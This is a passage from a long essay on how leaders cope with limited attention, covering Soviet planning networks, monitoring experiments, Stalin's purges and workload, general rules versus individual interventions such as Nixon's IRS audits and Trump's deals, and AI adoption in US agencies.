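The Soviet Union had a much larger plan, which failed for a different reason. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, began developing a national computer network for economic planning in the early 1960s. The system, later known as OGAS, would have linked a main centre in Moscow to as many as 200 regional centres and 20,000 local ones. Benjamin Peters tells its history in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016).

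Resistance within the government was the main obstacle to a Soviet computer network for planning, though planners did have too much information to process. Slava Gerovitch argues in *InterNyet* (2008) that ministries feared losing control of their information, and with it much of their power. A ministry that reports its own figures can hide spare capacity and bargain for an easier plan, and both are harder if others can see the original data. The finance ministry and the Central Statistical Administration also competed over who would run the network.

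The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, considered the plan in October 1970. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, were away. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed the network, and the committee approved a much weaker version. Ministries then built separate computer systems, many of which could not exchange data. The computers gave each ministry more control over its own enterprises but did not give the central leadership a shared view of the economy.

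### Experiments with phones and dashboards

Mobile phones later made it cheap to collect reports from distant officials, and economists have tested the effect in randomised experiments. In *Data and Policy Decisions* (2020), Michael Callen and colleagues studied one such system in Punjab, Pakistan. Health inspectors in randomly chosen districts received a smartphone app for recording their visits to rural clinics, and an online dashboard showed the results to senior officials.

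After six months, inspectors in these districts were visiting clinics 104 per cent more often than inspectors elsewhere. After a year the difference had fallen to about 44 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. The researchers found no clear evidence that the extra inspections made clinic staff in general more likely to come to work.

A second test came closer to Beer's idea of showing the centre only exceptions. Highlighting poorly performing clinics on the dashboard raised doctors' later attendance by about 75 per cent. The app therefore seems to have helped most when it directed a senior official's attention to a particular clinic.

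Karthik Muralidharan and colleagues tested a way to get information without relying on officials' own reports. *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (2021) covers a programme in the Indian state of Telangana that paid nearly a billion dollars to 5.7 million farmers. The government told officials in randomly chosen areas that callers would ask farmers whether they had received their money. As a result, 7.8 per cent fewer farmers went unpaid.

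The improvement was modest, but it cost only 3.6 cents for each additional dollar delivered. Callers could ask a simple question that farmers could answer reliably. It would be much harder to find out by telephone whether a school taught well or a regulator had made a sound decision. The experiment covered only one round of payments, so it cannot show whether officials would keep responding once they got used to the calls.

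Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues asked whether central monitoring makes local managers' knowledge less valuable. In *Information Technology and Government Decentralization* (2021), they studied government advisers who visit farmers in rural Paraguay, often far from any supervisor. The agriculture ministry gave some of them phones that recorded their location. Before the researchers assigned the phones at random, supervisors named the advisers they thought should have priority.

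The phones increased the share of farmers who had received a visit in the previous week by about 6 percentage points, a relative increase of roughly a fifth. The advisers whom supervisors had prioritized responded more strongly than the others, so the supervisors knew something useful that the ministry did not. That knowledge matters most when there are too few phones for every adviser and the ministry has to choose who gets one.

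## How autocrats govern with limited attention

An autocrat can overrule judges, ignore a parliament and dismiss any official, but he has no more hours in the day than a president. He may even have more to attend to, because people without independent courts have good reason to bring their disputes to him. Autocrats have coped by delegating to deputies, purging officials and letting subordinates guess what they want, though a few have tried to do the work themselves.

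### Philip II's paperwork

Philip II, who ruled Spain and its empire from 1556 to 1598, preferred papers to meetings and wrote comments on them by hand, often late into the night. Geoffrey Parker's *The Grand Strategy of Philip II* (1998) describes how he spent time on small details while urgent decisions waited. Letters from Mexico or Peru took months to reach him and then waited with his other papers. His officials joked that if death came from Spain, they would live to a great age, because decisions from there took so long to arrive.

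Philip kept the final decision for himself, but distant officials had to manage without one until he replied. Those in Spanish America could also suspend a royal order they thought mistaken, using the formula "I obey but do not comply". Philip would have faced this refusal by subordinates even if he had read every paper on the day it arrived.

### Able deputies and loyal ones

A ruler who does delegate has to worry that his deputy will join a plot against him. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011) why such a ruler might prefer a less able deputy. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls theirs the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies.

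In a simplified version of the argument, with invented numbers, half of all plots succeed if the deputy joins them, and the other half fail whatever he does. His post is worth 1 to him. The plotters promise him 1.5 if they win, and he loses everything if he joins a plot that fails.

An able deputy can tell a strong plot from a weak one. He joins the strong ones, because they give him 1.5 rather than the 1 he gets by staying loyal, and the ruler falls. A mediocre deputy who joined a plot without knowing its strength would get 1.5 half the time and nothing the other half, an average of 0.75. Since that is less than 1, he stays loyal.

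Now suppose that ruling is worth 100 to the ruler with an able deputy and 70 with a mediocre one, and that a plot arises with probability *q*. The able deputy betrays him in half of those cases, so hiring him is worth

100 × (1 − *q*/2).

This equals 70 when *q* is 0.6. A ruler who thinks a plot is less likely than that should hire the able deputy, and a more vulnerable ruler should hire the mediocre one. Even the mediocre deputy would join any plot whose leaders promised him more than 2.

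*Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), a Moscow Times column by one of the model's creators, calls it a "toy model", useful for the general idea but not for precise forecasts. The model also leaves out the ruler's time. A mediocre deputy makes more mistakes for the ruler to correct, so choosing him probably defeats part of the purpose of delegating. American presidents who insist on loyalty face a milder version of the problem, because an assistant secretary cannot seize the presidency.

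In later work, Egorov and Sonin add repression to the model. Repression makes an overthrow less likely but gives the ruler more to lose if one happens, so he values loyalty even more. His decisions then get worse, and bad decisions and repression reinforce each other.

### "Working towards the Führer"

Adolf Hitler disliked paperwork and regular hours, and his cabinet did not meet after February 1938. Ian Kershaw's essay "Working Towards the Führer" (1993) explains how such a government could still become steadily more radical. Kershaw took the phrase from a 1934 speech by Werner Willikens, an official in the Prussian agriculture ministry. Willikens said that Hitler could hardly order everything he meant to achieve, so everyone had a duty to work towards him along the lines he would wish.

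Officials who acted on their guesses about what Hitler wanted saved him a great deal of attention. They noticed the problems, proposed the measures and drafted the orders, and he had only to approve a proposal or let it go ahead. They also competed for his favour, and a harsher proposal was usually a safer guess than a milder one.

Kershaw's examples include the murder of disabled children, which began when a father petitioned Hitler for permission to have his severely disabled baby killed. Hitler's party chancellery, which handled private petitions to him, picked this one out for him. Hitler agreed, and chancellery officials turned the single case into a secret national programme.

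Anticipation causes problems for the ruler too. Agencies that guess differently about his wishes duplicate or obstruct one another's work, and he learns of many policies only after they have begun. The idea explains less about Nazi foreign policy and war, where Hitler made the main decisions himself.

### What purges reveal and destroy

Letting officials guess what the ruler wants works only if they want to please him, and he cannot examine the beliefs of a million party members. But he can apply one crude test to all of them, such as whether they met a quota, and replace those who failed. The Soviet Communist Party held a dozen mass purges between 1919 and 1971. The usual charge was opportunism, meaning that a member had joined for the jobs and access to special shops.

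Montagnes and Wolton (2019), in *Mass Purges*, treat these campaigns as a way to motivate officials and to sort them. In their model some officials share the ruler's aims, and the rest are opportunists. The ruler sees whether each official's project succeeded, but not what the official believes or how hard he worked. An official's effort, which equals his chance of success, is

*e* = *v* + *k*(*V* + *L*),

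where *v* is the value he places on success, *k* is the share of failed officials whom the ruler purges, *V* is what keeping his place is worth to him in the next period, and *L* is the severity of the punishment. Committed officials have a higher *v*. They fail less often, so failure is a rough sign of opportunism.

The table applies this formula to 1,000 imaginary officials, half of them committed. Success is worth 0.25 to a committed official and nothing to an opportunist, and the post has no other privileges. *V* is therefore about 0.03 for a committed official and 0 for an opportunist. The ruler purges everyone who fails, and half of the replacements are committed.

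| | Mild punishment (*L* = 0.2) | Harsh punishment (*L* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Committed officials who succeed | 48% | 78% |
| Opportunists who succeed | 20% | 50% |
| Officials purged | 659 | 359 |
| Committed officials purged by mistake | 259 | 109 |
| Opportunists who survive | 100 | 250 |
| Committed officials after replacement | 570 | 570 |

Harsher punishment makes all officials work harder, but it also makes opportunists behave more like believers, and more opportunists survive. The ruler ends up with the same number of committed officials either way. Montagnes and Wolton find that extra violence improves the choice of officials only while it is mild enough that the ruler still spares some of those who fail.

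If the violence is severe and the ruler can find much better replacements, he may also start to purge successful officials, because he can no longer learn much about them from their success. Montagnes and Wolton see this pattern in Stalin's purges of the 1930s, when, in a phrase they quote, "even enthusiastic compliance is no guarantee of safety". Chinese campaigns of the 1950s were less violent and more selective.

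Purges also destroy skill and knowledge of how an organisation works. In *The Dictator's Orders*, Gregory describes a campaign against "wreckers" in Soviet industry that began in 1929. Managers in the Donbass, a coal and steel region, reported that more than half of their specialists were in prison. Production suffered so badly that in January 1931 the Politburo forbade local parties to remove the directors of important factories without permission.

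Many local officials continued the campaign, and the leadership was still rebuking them in April 1933, more than two years after calling it off. Stalin had noticed the problem and issued a clear order, so lack of attention does not explain the delay. He had more success in 1938, when he stopped the much larger Great Terror with a single memorandum.

### Stalin's working day

Stalin's staff kept registers of visitors to his Kremlin office. Wheatcroft (2004), in *From Team-Stalin to Degenerate Tyranny*, finds about 2,800 visitors and 10,800 hours of meetings between 1930 and 1953. Stalin received visitors on 3,413 days, roughly half of his working days, for an average of just over three hours a day. Vyacheslav Molotov, who headed the government from 1930 to 1941, was present for 77 per cent of that time, so Stalin heard much of his information with the same few colleagues present.

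The registers can be compared with the number of items decided in the Politburo's name, which averaged about 3,000 a year in the 1930s, according to Michigan State University's *The Politbiuro in the 1930s*. The last column divides one of Wheatcroft's figures by the other.

| Year | Days with visitors | Hours with visitors | Politburo items | Minutes of meetings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 161 | 478 | 3,705 | 8 |
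| 1936 | 116 | 343 | 3,367 | 6 |
| 1939 | 250 | 931 | 3,080 | 18 |
| 1948 | 125 | 311 | 1,137 | 16 |
| 1951 | 47 | 94 | 3,214 | 2 |

These figures show that Stalin could not have discussed most decisions at any length, least of all in 1951, when he was 72 and rarely saw visitors. They do not measure how many minutes he spent on each item. He also read papers alone and dealt with business by letter during holidays that averaged 63 days a year, and many of the meetings concerned matters that never became Politburo items.

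The Politburo held 47 formal meetings in 1932 and nine in 1936, according to Rees in *Leaders and Their Institutions*. By the early 1930s, 60 or 70 people might attend a meeting with more than 100 items on the agenda. Stalin increasingly worked with small groups that he chose himself, while aides polled the other members, who almost always consented. Wheatcroft thinks Stalin wanted to control who took part in decisions rather than to decide alone.

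### The dictator's curse

Stalin meant to settle the important questions and leave the rest to others. Gregory and Harrison (2005), in *Allocation under Dictatorship*, find that he made far more decisions than he wished, and call this the "dictator's curse". Officials distrusted their subordinates, who passed even trivial questions upwards because they knew a superior could reverse anything they decided.

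The Soviet Politburo decided which factory would get three cars, who could travel abroad, and whether a Soviet car should follow a Buick or a Ford design. Gregory considers the thousands of requests for changes to the economic plan perhaps its heaviest burden. Answering them also undid earlier work. In the first quarter of 1933, the Politburo tripled Kazakhstan's allocation of trucks and sent 90 per cent of cars to the bodies that supervised farming, which made the approved plan for distributing vehicles useless.

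A larger staff could have taken on some of this work, but the staff at the top remained small. The party's Central Committee employed 375 people in January 1930, while the main industrial ministries had more than 10,000 each. In one central planning unit, a single official and a secretary handled all automobile and aviation business. Gregory suggests that the leaders may have found too few people they trusted. Stalin feared experts and complained that specialists in the state planning commission were making the real decisions and turning the Politburo into a court of appeals.

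### Checking the orders

The leadership issued almost 4,000 published decrees and more than 28,000 secret ones between 1930 and 1941, about seven a day in all. Only a few people knew of the 5,000 most secret decrees. Even the rules on secrecy were secret, which made them harder to enforce.

Stalin wrote to Molotov in 1930 that he worried orders would "remain completely on paper", and he proposed a permanent commission to check whether officials had carried them out. Yet *How Much Control is Enough?* (Markevich 2011) shows from the archives that he deliberately kept his inspection system small to save money and encouraged people to inform on their superiors instead. A small inspectorate could examine only some of the orders. Informers cost little, but they choose what to report, and some have grudges.

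Stalin did not fully trust the inspectors either, so he created more agencies to watch the same officials. Inspectors with the power to give instructions could also become rival authorities, a danger Markevich calls a "chaos of orders". Each new agency gave Stalin another set of reports to compare and more disputes to settle.

### Hiding bad news

Fear makes officials obey, but it also makes them careful about what they report. Stalin understood this and complained that his colleagues settled their disagreements before they came to him: "they want to make me a rubber stamp". He praised Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of the planning commission, for objecting openly. In December 1947 Voznesensky persuaded him to raise an investment limit from 40 billion roubles to 50 billion, and the final figure was 55 billion. Voznesensky's rivals later conspired against him, and the regime executed him, which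 gave other officials a reason to keep their objections to themselves.

Ministries hid what their projects cost and gave planners figures as late and in as little detail as they could. Factory managers reported goods they had not produced, a practice known as *pripiski*. Harrison's *Forging Success* (2009), a study of false accounting between 1943 and 1962, opens with a speaker who calls the practice "a system" that had survived decades of monitoring. Such false reporting weakens the case for purges as a method of selection. Montagnes and Wolton assume that the ruler learns the true results of the projects he judges. If officials can invent their results, a purge of those who missed their quotas will spare the officials who lie most convincingly.

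The worst consequences came in China, where Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign for very rapid growth, in 1958. Local officials competed to report record harvests, and the government announced 375 million tonnes of grain, almost twice the roughly 200 million it later acknowledged. It then took grain from the villages based on the inflated figures, which helped cause a famine that killed tens of millions of people. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, criticised the policy in 1959, and Mao dismissed him. Egorov and Sonin cite the Great Leap as a case in which better-informed subordinates had no chance to stop a disastrous decision.

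Chinese officials have continued to adjust their figures in calmer times. In *Juking the Stats?* (2016), the political scientist Jeremy Wallace compared provinces' reported economic growth with the growth in their electricity use, which is harder to falsify. The gap widened in years when provincial leaders changed. Growth and electricity use can diverge for innocent reasons, such as a shift from steel to services, but these would not normally coincide with changes of leadership.

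A leader who relies on such figures can believe he is well informed. He may read every report and still not know that a province is starving, so more time to read would not have solved Mao's problem.

### Personalist regimes

Some autocrats, unlike Stalin in his last years, share power with a party leadership or a group of officers who can contradict them. In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz compared dictatorships since 1946. They measured personalism, the concentration of power in the leader's hands, with indicators such as whether he personally controls the security services and high appointments.

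Researchers have found that personalist dictatorships are more likely than others to end in violence and less likely to give way to democracy. This fits the argument that such leaders surround themselves with people who owe them their positions and tell them little. The evidence is indirect because the data cover who controls appointments, not what leaders know or how they spend their time. Countries with weak parties and armies may also be more violent regardless of who rules them.

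### Monitoring by AI

AI offers autocrats a way to watch citizens and officials without relying on frightened subordinates. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. This is good evidence that AI can help a government control crowds, but it does not show that the rulers better understood why people were protesting.

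Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* (2026) that repression spoils the data that a government's AI systems learn from. People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so a model trained on their words learns little about what they think. Using data on Chinese censorship, he finds that AI censors become less accurate as earlier censorship and repression increase. Accuracy falls further in a crisis, when people start to reveal their real views. More data of the same kind does not easily fix the problem, but material from freer societies helps.

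Crises are also difficult because they are rare. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, developers who train a statistical model to do well on average accept worse results in rare situations, and the model may give no warning when one arises. The rare situation an autocrat most needs to recognise is the start of a revolt.

A computer can help monitor officials by comparing their salaries with their property, but Wolton, Wang and Lützenrath suggest in *Can Mass Purges Root out Corruption?* that very good detection can backfire. In their model, if the ruler detects theft so easily that nobody steals during an anti-corruption campaign, a mass purge always raises the proportion of corrupt officials. This is probably because corrupt officials hope to steal again later, so they value their posts more than honest officials do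 and work harder to keep them.

Officials can also switch the system off. In 2019 the South China Morning Post reported on Zero Trust, an AI system that searched Chinese government databases for signs of corruption, such as unexplained property transfers. It had caught thousands of officials in the few dozen counties and cities that tried it, and several of those local governments had stopped using it. The Soviet ministries that resisted Viktor Glushkov's computer network had also wanted to keep their records to themselves.

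## General rules and intervention in individual cases

A leader who decides about a named person, firm or case is making a retail intervention. A wholesale decision sets a general rule for everyone in the same position, including people the leader has never heard of. The Soviet Politburo once made a retail intervention when it decided which factory would get three cars. It could instead have adopted a rule, such as sending cars first to the factories farthest from a railway, and left a clerk to apply it.

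In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that freedom depends on general rules. He thought that people who obey general laws are not subject to another person's will, because the lawmakers don't know whom the laws will affect. A driver who knows the tax on petrol can plan around it. If an official set each driver's tax individually, he could use it to make drivers do what he wanted.

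In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king called Rex who abolishes the old laws, fails to write new ones and decides every dispute himself. After hundreds of decisions, neither he nor his subjects can find a pattern in them. Fuller thought that a ruler who governs by rules people can learn in advance treats them as responsible agents who can choose how to act. Rex's subjects can only wait for his verdict. Fuller also required officials to follow the rules they had announced, because a published rule does not help someone whom officials treat as an exception.

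General rules do not guarantee freedom. A ban on a religion can apply to everyone, and a careful drafter can describe one beneficiary without naming it. The German tariff of 1902 singled out Swiss cattle in general terms, by setting a special rate for brown or dappled cattle reared at least 300 metres above sea level that spent a month each summer above 800 metres.

### Why scarce attention favours rules

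One estimate based on Sullivan's diary figures puts the time a president has for running the executive branch at about 400 hours a year. In that time he could decide 1,200 individual cases at twenty minutes each. A change in income tax takes much longer to work out than a single case, but it applies to more than 150 million tax returns. A leader who wants to affect many people therefore has a practical reason to use general rules, apart from Hayek's arguments for them.

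In a country with three million companies, a leader who made 1,200 decisions, each about a different company, would reach one company in 2,500. The others would deal with officials who apply the same rules to all of them. But limited attention protects obscure people better than prominent ones, because leaders do not pick names at random. A newspaper that criticises the president is much more likely to attract his interest than a plumbing firm.

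Alexander Hamilton expected ambition to keep national leaders away from small matters too. In Federalist 17 he wrote that local administration held "slender allurements to ambition" for them, and that trying to take it over from the states would be troublesome and pointless. Yuval Levin, a conservative scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, quotes the passage in his article on the presidency, *Big Government Statesmanship* (2025). He concedes that the prediction failed, because the federal government took up the powers Hamilton thought its leaders would not want.

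### Jackson's warning to prosecutors

Scarce attention can also give officials an excuse to single people out. In April 1940 Attorney General Robert Jackson, later a Supreme Court justice, told the country's chief federal prosecutors that ten times the Justice Department's staff could not pursue every probable violation of federal law (Jackson 1940, *The Federal Prosecutor*). He said that strictly enforcing the traffic laws alone would mean arresting half the drivers on the road on any given morning. Prosecutors therefore have to choose their cases, which allows them to choose their defendants.

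Investigators normally start with a crime and look for the person who committed it. Jackson feared that prosecutors would do the reverse, "picking the man and then searching the law books". There are so many offences that a prosecutor could probably find at least a technical violation by almost anyone. The charge might even be true, and a court that looked only at that case might see nothing wrong, because the abuse lies in choosing this defendant over thousands of others who did the same thing.

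Jackson advised prosecutors to choose the cases with the most flagrant offences, the greatest public harm and the most certain proof. He also thought Washington should rarely overrule local prosecutors. Ultimately, he relied on prosecutors' character to prevent abuses of power, which a shortage of staff made easier. He said the qualities of a good prosecutor were as hard to define as those of a gentleman. The Jackson List's *The Federal Prosecutor in 1940 and in Hope Even Today* (2026) argues that the Justice Department's present leaders act from the kind of personal hostility he deplored.

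### Nixon's tax audits

Tax returns suit this method because they are complicated and many contain mistakes. On 8 September 1971 Richard Nixon told John Ehrlichman, his domestic policy adviser, to have the Internal Revenue Service audit three possible Democratic rivals, Hubert Humphrey, Edward Kennedy and Edmund Muskie. "There's a lot of gold in them thar hills," he said, on a tape quoted by The Christian Science Monitor.

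The White House expected the tax commissioner, Johnnie Walters, to cooperate. According to Tax Notes, an assurance from Attorney General John Mitchell had been decisive in getting Walters the nomination.

Aides pressed hardest over Lawrence O'Brien, the chairman of the Democratic Party. The Conversation's *The weaponization of the federal government has a long history* recounts that the IRS audited him during the 1972 campaign and found that he owed a fairly small amount, which he paid. Ehrlichman later admitted that he had wanted O'Brien in jail before the election. Ehrlichman insisted on another interview, which also produced nothing damaging. On 29 August he telephoned Walters to complain about "foot-dragging tactics" while George Shultz, the Treasury secretary, listened in. According to Time's *More Evidence*, Walters then told Shultz that he would give up his job any time Shultz wanted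 it.

Two weeks later John Dean, who had written the 1971 memorandum on using the government against political enemies, gave Walters a long list of people to investigate. It included Senator William Proxmire, the actor Paul Newman and the Playboy publisher Hugh Hefner. Walters said it would be "disastrous" to act on the request. Shultz looked at the list briefly and told Walters to do nothing. Neither man acted on it, although Dean kept pressing them.

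Edwards writes on the History Channel's website that a 1973 congressional investigation found the IRS had not harassed anyone on the longest of the White House's lists. That finding seems too generous, since O'Brien was on that list.

Walters's refusal did more than lack of time to stop the audits Dean wanted, but time also mattered. The election was only eight weeks away when Dean delivered the list, which left little chance to replace Walters with someone more willing. Ehrlichman could follow O'Brien's audit closely, but he could hardly have done so for everyone on the list.

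The refusal did not protect everyone, because some officials cooperated. Time reports that White House aides often bypassed the commissioners and got tax information from Vernon Acree, an assistant commissioner whom Nixon later promoted. Someone in the White House also leaked a tax report about the brother of George Wallace, a rival for the presidency, to a newspaper columnist.

In 1973 Johnnie Walters, a former IRS commissioner, gave congressional investigators a list of political opponents whom the Nixon White House had wanted the agency to investigate. The House Judiciary Committee cited the abuse of the IRS in an article of impeachment the next year. In 1998 Congress made it a crime for the president or White House staff to ask for an audit of a particular taxpayer. The law covers only individual cases, so the president can still propose tax rules for everyone.

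### Levin's argument about Trump's second term

In *You Can't Run Government Through Retribution*, Levin (2025) described Donald Trump's early second-term actions as responses to the frustrations of his first term. In his article on the presidency a few months later, Levin argued that presidents in general now make more decisions, "but smaller and narrower ones". He called Trump's approach the extreme case, "not even local, but individual".

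In January 2026 Levin told the journalist Ezra Klein that governing through individual deals had achieved less than it appeared to. A president can announce a deal with Brown University or the chip maker Nvidia in a day. A regulation takes years of proposals and public comments, but it applies to everyone and is likely to last. Klein suggested that deals also suit the public's limited attention, because a deal, unlike a long statute, is about the size of a news story. Outside the Beltway's *Less Than Meets the Eye?* quotes the interview at length.

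The record of 2025 gives Levin a good deal of support. Trump signed an estimated 38 bills, compared with 80 to 120 in other modern presidents' first years, according to Gulf Today's *The right may rue expanding presidential powers* (2026). In *the weakness of Trump's domestic strategy*, Peter Levine, a scholar of civic life at Tufts University, summarises Levin's articles for National Review and The Atlantic. Levine reports that Trump had issued fewer economically significant regulations than any of his four predecessors had by the same point, except Trump himself in his first term. Levin also told Klein that federal spending rose by 4 per cent in 2025, despite the publicity about cuts. The National Institutes of Health fell far behind its usual spending for six months, but spent its whole appropriation by the end of the fiscal year.

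Opponents had filed 573 lawsuits against the administration by the time of the interview. About 230 were still in progress, and the administration had lost 57 per cent of the rest, or roughly 200 cases.

These figures are a better measure of how much law Trump made than of how much he changed. A president who wants less regulation may not need many new rules, and one large statute can matter more than fifty small ones. Levine lists immigration enforcement and the use of the Justice Department against opponents as major exceptions, and says that Levin accepts most of these caveats. Outside the Beltway adds that the foreign aid agency USAID is probably gone for good, whatever happened to total spending.

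Davidoff Solomon and Zaring (2018) found in *Transactional Administration* that Trump's first administration already used deals as part of the ordinary work of government, whereas earlier governments had more often kept them for emergencies. Writers on the left and right describe his second term similarly. The left-wing American Prospect calls his economic policy "rule by deal", and *Trump's government by deal*, in the conservative Washington Examiner, contrasts his love of negotiation with fixed and predictable rules.

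### Law firms, universities, Intel and tariffs

Four groups of interventions from 2025 show how far such deals reached and how well they survived in court.

| Target | What the government obtained | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Law firms | $940 million in promised free legal work from nine firms | Four other firms sued and won; the government's appeal reached oral argument in May 2026 |
| Universities | $221 million from Columbia and a $50 million commitment from Brown, among others | Settlements bind only the universities that signed; Harvard sued and won in September 2025, and the government appealed |
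| Intel | About 10 per cent of the company, for $8.9 billion | Intel consented; lawyers disagree about whether the underlying statute allows it |
| Importers | Investment and price promises from firms seeking exemptions | The Supreme Court rejected the emergency tariffs in February 2026; tariffs under other statutes remained |

The orders against law firms came closest to what Jackson feared. They revoked lawyers' security clearances, restricted their access to government buildings and told agencies to end contracts with the firms or their clients. Judge Beryl Howell (2025), in *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, found that no earlier president had issued such an order against a law firm. According to the ruling in *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), the White House picked that firm for its causes, its clients and a lawyer it had once employed. The president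 could act against a firm just by signing an order, whereas Jackson's prosecutor had to find an offence and prove it to a jury.

All four firms that sued won permanent injunctions. The Justice Department dropped its appeal on 2 March 2026 and reversed that decision within 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders* (2026). The department argues that the Constitution lets the president decide who holds a security clearance. The American Bar Association's separate challenge was still in progress in August, according to Law360's *DOJ Renews Bid To Oust Susman From ABA Trump EO Case*. That month a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, an AI developer, holding that the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk in retaliation for its public criticism of the administration, Law360 reports.

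Columbia agreed in July 2025 to pay $200 million over three years, plus $21 million to settle claims of workplace discrimination, and regained most of about $400 million in cancelled grants. Brown promised $50 million over ten years to workforce training in Rhode Island. Harvard sued instead, and a judge ruled that the government had unlawfully cut off more than $2 billion of the university's research funding. These cases fit Levin's argument well, because the country has several thousand colleges and each new settlement needs its own negotiation.

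The government's stake in Intel fits the distinction between general rules and intervention in individual cases less well. On 7 August 2025 Trump called for the chip maker's chief executive to resign. Two weeks later the company agreed to give the government shares in return for $8.9 billion in federal grants, most of which it had already been promised. The stake concerns only one company, but the government can keep it for decades.

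Tariff exemptions can be general rules or favours to individual firms. In April 2025 the administration exempted smartphones and computers from its new tariffs on most countries. The exemption named products rather than firms, but Apple gained a great deal from it, much as Swiss farmers had in 1902. The drug company Pfizer later negotiated three years of relief from planned drug tariffs in return for lower prices and new investment. Levine thinks that imposing tariffs at will and then excusing chosen firms may have increased Trump's power even if it changed the economy little. A firm with a temporary exemption has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the president. But exemptions from tariffs imposed under the emergency powers law became worthless when the Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that the law did not authorise tariffs.

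### How a few threats can discipline many

Levin's measures may miss the people who changed their behaviour before anyone threatened them. Suppose 200 law firms are willing to sue the government, and the White House has time to punish five a year. Each firm then has a 2.5 per cent chance of being punished in a given year. If punishment costs a firm $400 million, the expected cost is $10 million a year, and any firm that values such cases at less than that has reason to stop taking them.

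If 180 firms drop out, the remaining 20 each face a risk of 25 per cent and an expected cost of $100 million. The threat becomes ten times as strong, although the White House has done no extra work. Quick court victories weaken the threat. If a firm can get an order blocked after losing $20 million, the expected cost for each of the original 200 is $500,000, and far fewer drop out.

Something like this seems to have happened to large American law firms. *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (Masnick 2026) cites reporting that they are mostly missing from the many legal challenges to Trump's policies. The article also notes that it is unclear how much of the promised free work the firms have done, so the deterrent may have mattered more than the deals. The orders probably do not explain all of the firms' absence, because large firms also have business reasons to avoid suing the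 government. Law360's *Boutique Firms Emerge As Trump Admin's 'Achilles' Heel'* reports that smaller firms, which are less afraid of retribution, have taken a disproportionate share of the cases.

Regulators also make examples of firms, and a few well-publicised fines can persuade a whole industry to obey a safety rule. Firms in that industry can read the rule to learn how to avoid a fine. A law firm that wants to avoid the president's anger has no such rule to read, so it has to guess which clients would provoke him and may turn away some he would never have noticed.

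### Clemency and exceptions to rules

Some individual interventions correct injustices that general rules produce. No legislature can foresee every case, and Hamilton defended the president's power to pardon in Federalist 74, arguing that criminal law needs "easy access to exceptions". In June 2018 Trump freed Alice Johnson, who had served 21 years of a life sentence for a first, non-violent drug offence. The celebrity Kim Kardashian had met him a week earlier to plead for her, but most prisoners with similar sentences had nobody who could get such a meeting.

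Barack Obama tried to make clemency less dependent on access. His administration published criteria for prisoners who would have received shorter sentences under current law, and lawyers screened the applications. More than 30,000 people asked him to shorten their sentences during his presidency, and he did so for 1,715.

Many federal prisoners were serving long terms for crack cocaine offences. Congress reduced the penalties in 2010, but only for people not yet sentenced. In 2018 it let those sentenced earlier ask a judge for the same reduction, and by the middle of 2020 judges had shortened more than 3,000 sentences without the president having to review any of the cases.

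## AI tools in government offices since 2023

Judges could shorten those sentences without the president because Congress had given them a rule to apply. Officials in several countries now use AI systems to apply rules in a similar way, such as by checking grant applications against a presidential order. They also use AI to summarise documents, draft regulations and look for disloyal staff, and a few leaders have asked chatbots for advice.

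### Counting the tools in US agencies

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told every agency to use more AI and remove barriers to its adoption, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Agencies must also list their uses of AI at least once a year. The combined list for 2025, which OMB published in April 2026, has 3,611 entries. Each entry is a "use case", such as a translation tool for border officers or an experiment at NASA.

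The Washington Examiner and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) both report that federal agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 AI use cases. That figure is probably too high. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds the list from OMB's file, counts 1,480 in those two stages. Agencies appear to have given no stage for the other 338.

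| Stage | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planned or in development | 1,479 | 41% |
| Deployed | 1,040 | 29% |
| Pilot | 440 | 12% |
| Retired | 314 | 9% |
| No stage given | 338 | 9% |

Reports also differ on growth. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a 105 per cent increase in a year, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives nearly 70 per cent, probably because it uses a later and fuller version of the 2024 list as its baseline. Some of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but its spokeswoman said its actual use of AI had not changed much.

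The list leaves out some of the most widely used tools. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that the list also omits the work of DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting group. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report ordinary commercial products together instead of one by one, so a chatbot that 10,000 people use every day may add less to the total than a laboratory's abandoned experiment. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a chatbot in 2025.

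Adopting AI tools takes senior officials' attention. Current and former government technologists told Brookings that projects did best when a supervisor gave them room to experiment. Some leaders did not understand the technology or had no time to learn about it. Agencies also rely heavily on outside firms, which were involved in 72 per cent of the deployed AI uses whose origins are known.

### Reading and summarising

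Most officials probably first used AI at work to summarise a document or find something in one. In March 2025, after a pilot with about 150 people, DOGE gave a chatbot called GSAi to about 1,500 employees of the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing (Nolan 2025). The agency had been developing the chatbot for 18 months, according to Tech Policy Press, so the project began under Joe Biden.

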